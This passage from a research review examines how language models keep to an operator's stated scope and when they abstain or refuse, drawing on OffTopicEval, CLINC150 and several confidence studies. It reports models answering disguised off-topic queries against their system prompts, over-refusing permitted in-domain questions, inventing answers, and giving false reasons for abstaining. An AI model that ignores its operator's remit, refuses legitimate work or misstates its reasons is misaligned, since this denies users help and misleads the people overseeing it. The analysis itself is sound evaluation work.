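Engineers had to deal with scope before general-purpose assistants existed. Many task assistants sorted each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as a bank transfer, and ran the matching function. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) made the problem measurable in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, which introduced a collection of 23,700 short queries now known as CLINC150. It contains 150 queries for each of 150 supported intents and 1,200 that match none of them.

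Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes by paid online workers who had tried to write a query for a supported intent. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the queries that the team intended to be out of scope actually were, and sorting them took expert knowledge of the intents. For example, a request to send a text to "mom" is supported but a request to create a contact for her is not, and someone who hasn't seen the list of supported intents can't tell this from the wording.

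Larson and colleagues compared three ways of detecting out-of-scope queries:

- add a 151st class to the classifier and train it on out-of-scope examples;
- train the classifier on the 150 intents only, and reject a query if its highest probability is below a threshold;
- run a separate filter first, and classify only the queries that pass.

The table shows results for BERT, an early language model that was the most accurate classifier on supported intents. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system detected.

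| Scheme | Out-of-scope training examples | Accuracy on supported intents | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate filter | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The threshold did better than an extra class trained on 100 examples and worse than one trained on 250. It also needed some examples, because Larson and colleagues used another 100 out-of-scope queries to choose the cut-off. Its performance was erratic. For Rasa, a platform for building assistants, halving the training data for each intent cut the threshold's recall from 31.2% to 1.0%. The best recall in the study was 66.0%, which Rasa achieved with an extra class and 250 examples. Even then, about a third of the out-of-scope queries would have triggered a function the user had not asked for.

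Confidence works to some extent here because the classifier's training defines the boundary. An assistant of this kind has no abilities beyond its 150 functions, so any task outside its assignment is also one it cannot do. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can draft a contact entry even if its operator has not assigned it that task.

Chen and Yu (2021) later broadened the label further in *GOLD*, counting a request as out of scope if it was either unlike the training data or familiar but ambiguous. In one of their three data sets, they merged turns labelled "ambiguous" with those labelled "out-of-scope". A detector trained on the merged group cannot identify which requests a clarifying question would resolve.

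Detection has since improved. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses two existing models to turn each request into vectors, and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier has an extra class for unsupported requests, trained on questions from an unrelated data set and on artificial points made by blending the vectors of two different supported intents. The system also rejects any request whose highest class probability falls below a threshold (0.7 in the experiments).

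Rashwan and colleagues tested DROID by choosing 25%, 50% or 75% of a data set's intents as supported and treating the rest as unsupported. They report F1, which combines the share of unsupported requests detected with the share of rejections that were justified. On Banking77, a set of 77 kinds of banking request, DROID's average F1 for unsupported requests was 94.1%, against 43.9% for a plain softmax threshold. On CLINC150 it was 95.9%. (The paper prints identical softmax results for CLINC150 and a third data set, so at least one of those baselines must be wrong.)

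These figures cannot be compared with the 2019 recall. When only 25% of CLINC150's intents are supported, 80% of the test requests are unsupported, and a system that rejected everything would have an F1 of 89%. DROID's 98.6% in that setting is still very good, especially since it also classified the supported requests well.

In this protocol the boundary moves between runs, so a query supported in one run can be unsupported in the next. But Rashwan and colleagues retrain the classifier each time, so the confidence score changes along with the boundary. An operator who edits a system prompt can move the boundary without retraining the model.

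In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a confidence score can fail to separate supported from unsupported requests when it has not been trained on the boundary between them. They took an unmodified language model, Llama 2 7B, and split the Banking77 intents into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones. The highest probability in the model's output separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.468, about chance. A simple classifier trained on hidden states from one layer, using labelled examples of both groups, reached 0.958. The hidden states therefore distinguished the kinds of request well, but the information about which kinds were supported had to come from the labels. To catch 95% of the unsupported requests, even this classifier would have rejected 18% of the supported ones.

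Output probability did much better on two splits built from CLINC150's banking and travel requests, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.91. A score that doesn't take the remit into account can still separate requests inside it from those outside it if the two groups happen to differ in some other way.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), by contrast, treat scope itself as a statistical pattern. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, they assume that in-scope requests follow a characteristic distribution and learn it from in-scope examples alone. Their method breaks a model's hidden states down into features, records which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and classifies requests with unusual transitions as out of scope. The method worked about as well as a strong existing one on several data sets with broad categories, but its performance fell sharply on CLINC150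 with the smaller of two models. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features were too coarse to separate 150 narrow intents.

Examples can convey habits that an operator would find hard to put into instructions. But if the dealer bans financing tomorrow, the examples will still include loan questions it approved yesterday. The detector will keep letting such questions through until someone removes those examples and retrains it, and they have to consult the new rule to know which examples to remove.

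### OffTopicEval

General-purpose assistants usually receive their remit as text. To test whether they keep to it, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank's helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt describes the agent's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist manipulation, and what to say to an off-topic request. It also gives examples of answers and refusals. Every agent then receives three sets of queries:

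- **In-domain questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each agent, and three people checked them. Only questions that all three judged to be in scope stayed in the set.
- **Plainly off-topic questions.** All agents get the same 3,351 exam questions, on subjects such as astronomy, law and chemistry.
- **Reworded off-topic questions.** A language model rewrote the exam questions to look like requests for each particular agent. An automated check found that 98.6% kept their original content.

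With versions in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, this makes more than 220,000 tests for a model.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: *A*, the share of in-domain questions accepted, and *R*, the average of the refusal rates for the two off-topic sets.

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

An agent that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. In English, the model Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of the in-domain questions. It refused 99.32% of the plainly off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones, so *R* is 64.01% and the score is 77.77. The table gives English results for some of the 26 models tested.

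| Model | In-domain accepted | Plainly off-topic refused | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
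| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |

The best commercial models of 2025 did well, but most open-weight models did not. Mistral scored fairly high but refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. There appear to be no published OffTopicEval scores for models released in 2026, so the table may understate what current models can do. But greater ability may not be enough to keep a model within its remit. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of security agents with stated limits on where they may operate, models with very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to those limits.

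Low confidence in the answer cannot explain which off-topic questions the models refused. Five of the open-weight models answered between 81% and 85% of the original exam questions correctly, so they could often answer questions that the agents were supposed to decline. When the questions were reworded for the bank's helper, accuracy fell to between 67% and 71%. If low confidence had caused the refusals, rewording should have increased them. Instead, Llama-3.3's refusal rate across all agents fell from 69.7% to 4.2%.

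Unfamiliarity does not explain the pattern either. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the plainly off-topic questions and refused most of the reworded ones. But in a map of the queries' meanings, the plainly off-topic questions were well separated from the medical scheduler's own questions, and the reworded ones were somewhat closer.

Vague remits are also unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. An exam question about astronomy is clearly outside the remit of a bank's assistant, and the unanimity rule removed ambiguous in-domain questions. OffTopicEval is therefore much better evidence of how often models break a clear rule than of how they handle real doubt about what a rule covers.

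Compliance also depended on the conversation so far. Lei and colleagues let a human resources agent answer one reworded off-topic question, then asked it more off-topic questions without changing the remit in its system prompt. Llama-3.3's refusal rate in this role fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plainly off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for reworded ones.

### Reminders and wrongly refused questions

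Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training, each a short instruction added after the user's message. P-ground instructs the model to refer back to the system prompt before it responds, and Q-ground instructs it to reduce the query to its simplest form and then respond to that. The table shows the English rates before and after adding P-ground.

| Model | In-domain questions wrongly refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
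|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% → 1.7% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 53.9 → 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15.4% → 13.8% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 65.1 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 89.0 → 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 79.9 → 71.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26.3% → 62.9% | 18.2% → 69.3% | 63.9 → 51.2 |

The reminder had almost no downside for Llama-3.3, but it made Flash-Lite wrongly refuse 43% of in-domain questions. The effect could be worse in other languages. In Hindi, Mistral 24B wrongly refused 81% of in-domain questions with the reminder, up from 33%. With Q-ground, Flash-Lite wrongly refused only 18% of in-domain questions and refused 71% of the reworded questions, for a score of 83.6.

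A reminder can raise the refusal rate in two ways. It may help a model tell off-topic requests from legitimate ones, or it may simply make the model readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of off-topic questions refused, *F* is the share of in-domain questions refused, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a *d*′ of 0. On reworded questions, P-ground made Llama-3.3 much better at telling the two kinds apart, raising its *d*′ from about 0.9 to 3.2. Flash-Lite's *d*′ rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7, so most of its extra refusals came from a greater readiness to refuse questions of either kind.

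Llama-3.3 went from missing nearly all the disguised questions to refusing most of them, although the reminder added no information about the remit or the request. The model could evidently recognise these questions but had not been applying its instructions. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsure what is in scope.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tried to strengthen the system prompt's effect more directly. At each step the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a generic one. The method multiplies the difference between the two sets of scores by a strength α and adds the result to the scores from the operator's prompt. When α = 0, the model behaves normally.

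They tested five older open-weight models on a sample of OffTopicEval. As α rose from 0 to 2, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate for plainly off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 80.7%, but its acceptance rate for in-domain questions fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. The paper describes in-domain acceptance as stable or rising, but its results show a fall for all five models. Llama's *d*′ for plainly off-topic questions dropped from about 1.4 to 0.7, while the other four models' values changed by less than 0.2. Dong and colleagues' method therefore mostly made models more likely to refuse, without helping them distinguish off-topic questions from in-domain ones.

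### Missing information labelled as out of scope

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that act in software such as chat programs and websites. It defines "Out of Scope Queries" as queries that fit the conversation but go beyond the boundaries of the agent's task. The test freezes an agent's situation just before it has to reply, and a second model judges the agent's next action. An agent gets the top mark for recognising the problem and asking for clarification, a middle mark for partly acknowledging it, and zero for inventing an answer or ignoring the query.

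In one example, an agent has to get a list of the people who attended a meeting. It asks a colleague, who wants to know which department organised the meeting, but the agent hasn't been told. DeepSeek's chat model made up an answer, the engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash put the question to the user who had assigned the task.

The agent was allowed to answer the colleague, and doing so would have been a normal part of the task, but it lacked the information. The right response was to find out, as it usually is when an answer is doubtful. The question was in scope in the sense used for CLINC150 or OffTopicEval. At least in this example, the category tests whether an agent detects a gap in its knowledge, and a good confidence score might be enough to pass.

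Agents often failed the test. Among models with complete results, the share of replies that were invented or otherwise rated zero ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 50% for Llama-3.3 70B and a small Qwen model. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed with human ratings in only about 76% of 160 cases sampled from the whole benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on open-ended conversation encourages agents to fill gaps with plausible guesses.

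### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the stated remit and measures a model's confidence in its answers to the same questions, though several studies come close.

Lei and colleagues repeated their tests with shortened system prompts, adding one paragraph at a time. With only the first paragraph, Llama-3.3 refused 18.4% of plainly off-topic exam questions. It refused 84.6% with six paragraphs and 70.7% with all eight. The questions were the same each time, so the refusals depended on the instructions. But the extra paragraphs mainly described the same remit in more detail, and the researchers did not record the model's confidence in its answers.

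In another experiment, they reversed the remit of two agents by writing a second system prompt that told each agent to reject its usual questions and accept off-topic ones. They gave three small models 15 in-domain questions under both prompts and computed a direction from the differences in hidden states. Shifting the models' hidden states along this direction raised the OffTopicEval score by 2.6 to 17.1 points, after they searched for the best layer and strength. One model did best when shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected, so the direction may not represent the remit. The experiment is structured correctly, with the same questions on both sides of the boundary, but it did not measure confidence either.

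In the most recent study of this kind, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests and varied only the system prompt. Some prompts emphasised answering, others refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in readiness to refuse that other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d*′, which measures how well a model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusal than under those that emphasised answering.

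This shows that instructions can change a model's decisions about identical requests without making it much better at judging them. But Gupta and Tanwisuth studied safety refusals, where an unsafe request remains unsafe whatever the system prompt says, whereas the correct decision about a remit depends on the prompt. They also tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and did not measure confidence in answers.

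The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A tester could take questions about repairs and financing with known answers, and write one remit that allows only repairs and another that allows only financing. For each question under each remit, the model would give the tester a draft answer, a confidence score for the draft, and a probability that the operator permits the request. If the remit is separate from confidence in practice as well as in principle, changing the remit should hardly change the confidence scores, but the probabilities of permission should swap between repair and financing questions.

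Confidence might instead fall whenever the remit excludes a question, even though the drafts remain just as accurate. The confidence score would then mix doubt about the answer with doubt about scope, though the two would still be different. A designer who treated every low score as a reason to search would sometimes send the assistant to look for answers it already had.

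## Whether confidence and answerability come apart on the same questions

The experiment on scope is still missing, but researchers have compared confidence with answerability on the same questions. A model can reply fluently to a question that has no correct answer, so a confidence score might also fail to show whether a question is answerable.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two probabilities that a language model can give about its own knowledge:

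- P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. The model answers a question, then sees its answer again and has to label it true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true".
- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. It doesn't refer to any particular answer.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK) through an extra output at the end of the question. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", so the ideal P(IK) was 2/3.

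*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes training models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was trained only on trivia questions, P(IK) separated the trivia questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC was only 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on a story-completion task. Training on four kinds of task, including story completion, raised these two figures to 0.752 and 0.853.

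P(IK) also depended on information supplied with the question. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with different training data. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own abilities, but the differences were small.

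Neither probability singles out unanswerable questions. P(IK) should be close to zero both for a question about a fact the model never learned and for a question with no answer, but a search could help only with the first.

### Four readouts on three kinds of question

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether different signals distinguish these two cases. The study tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, most of them on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Wagner could therefore sort the questions for each model into those it answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that were unanswerable.

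Wagner measured answer confidence in two ways, using the average log-probability of the words in the answer and the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word. Wagner also recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, and then trained simple classifiers, or readouts, to predict correctness and answerability from the confidence measures and from the hidden state. The table shows their AUROCs on questions not used in training.

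| Source and property | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence → correct or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answer confidence → answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state → correct or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state → answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

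Answer confidence predicted correctness fairly well in four of the five models but predicted answerability poorly in all five. The hidden state predicted answerability very well. In the three largest models, it also predicted correctness better than answer confidence did, so the hidden state doesn't only reflect answerability.

The comparison favours the hidden state, because a classifier can learn much more from thousands of numbers than from two. The hidden state also carries information about the question's topic, which the two confidence numbers do not carry.

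### The L-shaped pattern

The table shows how the signals differ in Gemma 2 2B by giving their averages for the three groups, in standard deviations above or below the overall average. The answerability score is read from the hidden state.

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

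Correct answers score high on both confidence and answerability, wrong answers score high only on answerability, and unanswerable questions score low on both. Confidence therefore separates correct answers from the other two groups but hardly separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The answerability score does separate those two, but it hardly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

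The other models showed the same pattern, with one small exception. Qwen2.5 3B was measurably more confident in its answers to unanswerable questions than in its wrong answers to answerable ones.

Part of this pattern could have come from the training labels, because the answerability readout was trained on data that grouped correctly and wrongly answered questions together. Wagner retrained it without the wrongly answered questions, then used it to score them. Their scores still fell 71% to 85% of the way from the average for unanswerable questions to the average for correctly answered ones, so the models' hidden states themselves group wrongly and correctly answered questions together.

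Someone who thinks one confidence score is enough could be content with the L shape, since a single threshold can block both low-confidence groups.

The low AUROCs for answerability also depend on how often the models got answerable questions wrong. Suppose a model's confidence is higher on a correctly answered question than on an unanswerable one 75% of the time, and higher on a wrongly answered question than on an unanswerable one 50% of the time. If the model gets 30% of answerable questions right, the AUROC is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.575. If it gets 90% right, the AUROC is 0.725. A stronger model's confidence might therefore be a better guide to answerability, even if those two percentages stayed the same.

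### What the wording gives away

SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. Wagner trained a classifier on only the words in each question, and it detected the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the hidden state's success may therefore come from topic and vocabulary.

A second collection, CREPE, largely avoids this problem. Its questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner used 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without. The table compares the results on the two collections, with ranges across the five models.

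| Signal | SelfAware: unanswerable questions | CREPE: false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Readout of the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, the hidden-state signal fell to about 0.7, which is useful but far from reliable. It still beat the word-based classifier by about the same margin, 0.10 to 0.14. A readout trained on SelfAware also reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about answerability that does not depend on either collection's vocabulary.

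Asking the model directly helped in some cases. Wagner used the probability that a model would answer "yes" to "Can you correctly answer the following question?" as a version of P(IK), without the training that Kadavath and colleagues gave their models. On SelfAware, its AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but between 0.59 and 0.66 for the three Qwen models. On CREPE, asking whether the question rested on a false premise gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models, but 0.43 for Qwen2.5 3B, which classified nearly every question as sound.

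Answer confidence can also be the better signal. Wagner asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about real countries and invented ones. The model was less confident about the invented names, so confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, while the hidden-state readout trained on SelfAware reached only 0.76. Confidence seems to fail mainly when a model is highly confident in its answer to an unsound question.

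In another test, Wagner changed only the country in statements about capitals, languages and currencies. Readouts of internal states detected countries outside the model's reliable knowledge with AUROCs from 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output confidence. But these countries, which included Nauru and the Comoros, were real, so the test concerns the limits of a model's knowledge rather than whether a question has an answer.

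CREPE's questions call for long explanations, which Wagner could not score as right or wrong. The evidence for the L-shaped pattern therefore comes only from SelfAware, where the wording of the questions reveals the most about whether they are answerable. All five models are also small by current standards, and Wagner does not claim that the results hold for much larger ones.

### Challenging false premises

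Telling a model to look for false premises will not help much if it cannot recognise them. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 240 CREPE questions, half of which contained a false premise. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also objected to 57% of the questions that had none.

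Wagner then gave the extra instruction only for the 35% of questions that looked most suspicious according to the hidden-state readout. The model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When the 35% were chosen at random, the rates were 26% and 20%, so the improvement didn't come merely from using the instruction less often. Results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

The paper describes this as tripling the precision of the challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that were justified, and that share rose from about 56% to 75%. It would be lower on the forum itself, where about a quarter of the questions have a false premise. Out of 1,000 forum questions, the model would challenge 105 of the 250 with a false premise and 105 of the 750 sound ones, so half of its challenges would be mistaken.

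### Two thresholds and their guarantee

Wagner also tested a policy under which the model answers only if its answerability score passes one threshold and its answer confidence passes another. The policy may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and may let through at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner compared policies by how many of the model's correct answers they kept.

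| Policy | Correct answers kept by Llama 3.1 8B | Models on which the policy met both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 5 of 16 (0.31) | Gemma 2B, Qwen 7B, Llama 8B |
| Answerability threshold | 7 of 16 (0.44) | Qwen 7B, Llama 8B, Qwen 14B |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (0.75) | Llama 8B, Qwen 14B |
| One learned score from both signals | 13 of 16 (0.81) | Gemma 2B, Llama 8B |

For Llama, using two thresholds kept more than twice as many correct answers as using a confidence threshold alone. But the two thresholds met both limits on only two of the five models, and the comparison is based on 16 questions. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy passed 68 times for Llama and kept an average of 59% of correct answers.

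To check the limits, Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and counted the errors on another. Llama answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions in this second part. If its true rate of answering such questions were 7%, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so Wagner took 7% as an upper bound. The model failed to withhold 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gave an upper bound of 38%. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

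The guarantee covers new questions from the same source as the test questions, so it would not cover questions from a dealer's customers if the test questions came from SelfAware. The limits also allow many bad answers. Suppose Llama receives 100 answerable questions, of which it would get 42 right, and 100 unanswerable ones. Without breaking either limit, it could keep 32 correct answers, give 29 wrong ones and answer 15 unanswerable questions. More than half of its replies would then be bad.

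A learned score that combined both signals kept one more correct answer than the two thresholds. The study reports bounds on both risks for the learned score as well, although Wagner argues that only two thresholds allow a separate guarantee for each risk. Unlike the two thresholds, the learned score does not show the reason for each refusal.

On CREPE, a dataset of natural questions, Wagner set a threshold on the hidden-state readout to guarantee that each model would answer at most 15% of the questions with false premises. Four of the five models met this limit, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the final test.

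### Whether confidence causes abstention

A readout can find information that the model never uses when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, therefore tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and recorded its confidence in its choice. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The higher the original confidence, the less often GPT-4o abstained, and at a confidence of about 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or any other factor they measured. But a model of abstention based on confidence alone fitted the data only modestly (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no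 improvement over predicting the same abstention rate for every question), so confidence was far from a complete explanation.

In the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then shifted the hidden states along this direction while the model answered 500 other questions. Without any shift, the abstention rate was 28.2%. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

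This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention. But the direction may represent a preference for answering as well as confidence, because the researchers defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a change in confidence, but their measure of that change also included the probability of abstaining.

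Abstention depended on more than one kind of confidence. The researchers also had each of four models rate in words how likely its answer was to be correct, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the output probabilities did, but they improved predictions of abstention for all four models.

Every question in the experiment had a correct answer, although the prompt included a warning that some might have none. The results therefore show that confidence can drive abstention, but they don't show whether recognising an unanswerable question has a separate effect.

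### How closely refusals follow errors

Even if confidence drives refusals, a model may refuse the wrong questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index to measure this. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

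Pan and colleagues estimate the index by first letting the model refuse questions, then making it answer the ones it refused. Suppose an assistant refuses 40 of 100 questions, gets 30 of those wrong when forced to answer, and gets 20 of the other 60 wrong. The index is then about 0.59. If the assistant had gotten only 20 of the 40 refused questions wrong, the index would be lower, because the error rate among refused questions (50%) would be closer to the rate among the others (33%).

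Across 16 models on a set of short factual questions, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. More accurate models did not reliably have a higher index. Prompts that encouraged caution made the models refuse far more often but usually changed the index much less, which means the models did not become much better at choosing what to refuse.

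Refusals followed errors less closely when the data included questions without a usable answer. The index measuring this relationship averaged 0.48 across five models on questions about facts from Wikipedia. It fell to 0.32 when Pan and colleagues mixed in questions whose accompanying text lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when they mixed in questions with contradictory texts. This fits Wagner's finding that a good signal of wrong answers may be a poor signal of unanswerable questions. However, one of the five models, Mistral Large, scored slightly higher when the answer was missing.

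### Abstaining on solvable questions

The wording of a prompt can also make a model abstain when it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "Abstention Inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding it to exam questions with four possible answers had little effect.

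Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had little effect, changing the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One response explained the choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. Their accuracy on all the problems had been about 79%, so they tended to abstain on the harder ones, and much of the abstention may have reflected real doubt. Removing the option also gives the model a hint, because it implies that the premises settle the question one way or the other.

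These results are compatible with the view that confidence drives abstention, because a prompt may change the level of confidence at which the model answers. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions when its prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions. Had it kept its original answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

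Training seems to affect this tendency too. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied models trained only to predict text, which chose "none of the above" too rarely. Ling and colleagues compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 before and after training to follow instructions. Among the smaller models, the instruction-trained versions chose "Unknown" more often, but the difference mostly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

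The models also gave the wrong reason for abstaining. Ling and colleagues asked them whether they had been unable to solve the problem or whether the problem had no answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although all of these problems had answers.

### Answerable questions outside the remit

The experiments on answerability are only partly relevant to whether a system needs a separate signal for whether a request is in scope. Chris White's request for a Python script would probably pass both of Wagner's thresholds, although it was out of scope for the car dealer's chatbot. A customer who asks what is causing a rattle, without describing the car or the noise, has asked a question that is in scope but unanswerable. An operator can also change the scope without changing which questions have answers.

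An assistant would similarly score lower on the Refusal Index if it correctly declined off-topic requests it could have answered well, because those refusals would not correspond to questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues restrict the index to factual questions and warn that it may not suit other kinds of refusal, such as safety refusals.

The closest evidence on stated rules is another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in the same study, which told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given level. That level affected abstention about as much as the model's confidence recorded earlier, when it had no option to abstain. Confidence recorded after the model had read the rule was different because it already reflected the rule. An experiment on the remit would have to address the same problem.

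## Whether different refusals share a mechanism inside the model

A model may give nearly the same apology when asked about a novel that doesn't exist and when asked for a stranger's home address, but the two refusals could come from different processes inside the model. If these processes overlap, teaching the model to admit ignorance may also change how often it declines harmful requests, and a monitor that reads only the shared part could predict a refusal without identifying the reason.

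### How researchers compare refusals

Researchers usually begin by computing a direction for each kind of refusal. They collect prompts that the model should decline and matched controls that it should answer, record the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average hidden state for refusal prompts − average hidden state for controls.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair a question about who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Because the questions match, subtracting one group's average from the other's mostly cancels the topic and the wording. Any other difference between the groups stays in the result. If the refusal prompts were all about medicine and the controls all about cooking, the direction would partly represent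 medicine. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this problem in a small Qwen model, where a plain difference of averages picked up the questions' topics and how current they were.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* line up:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

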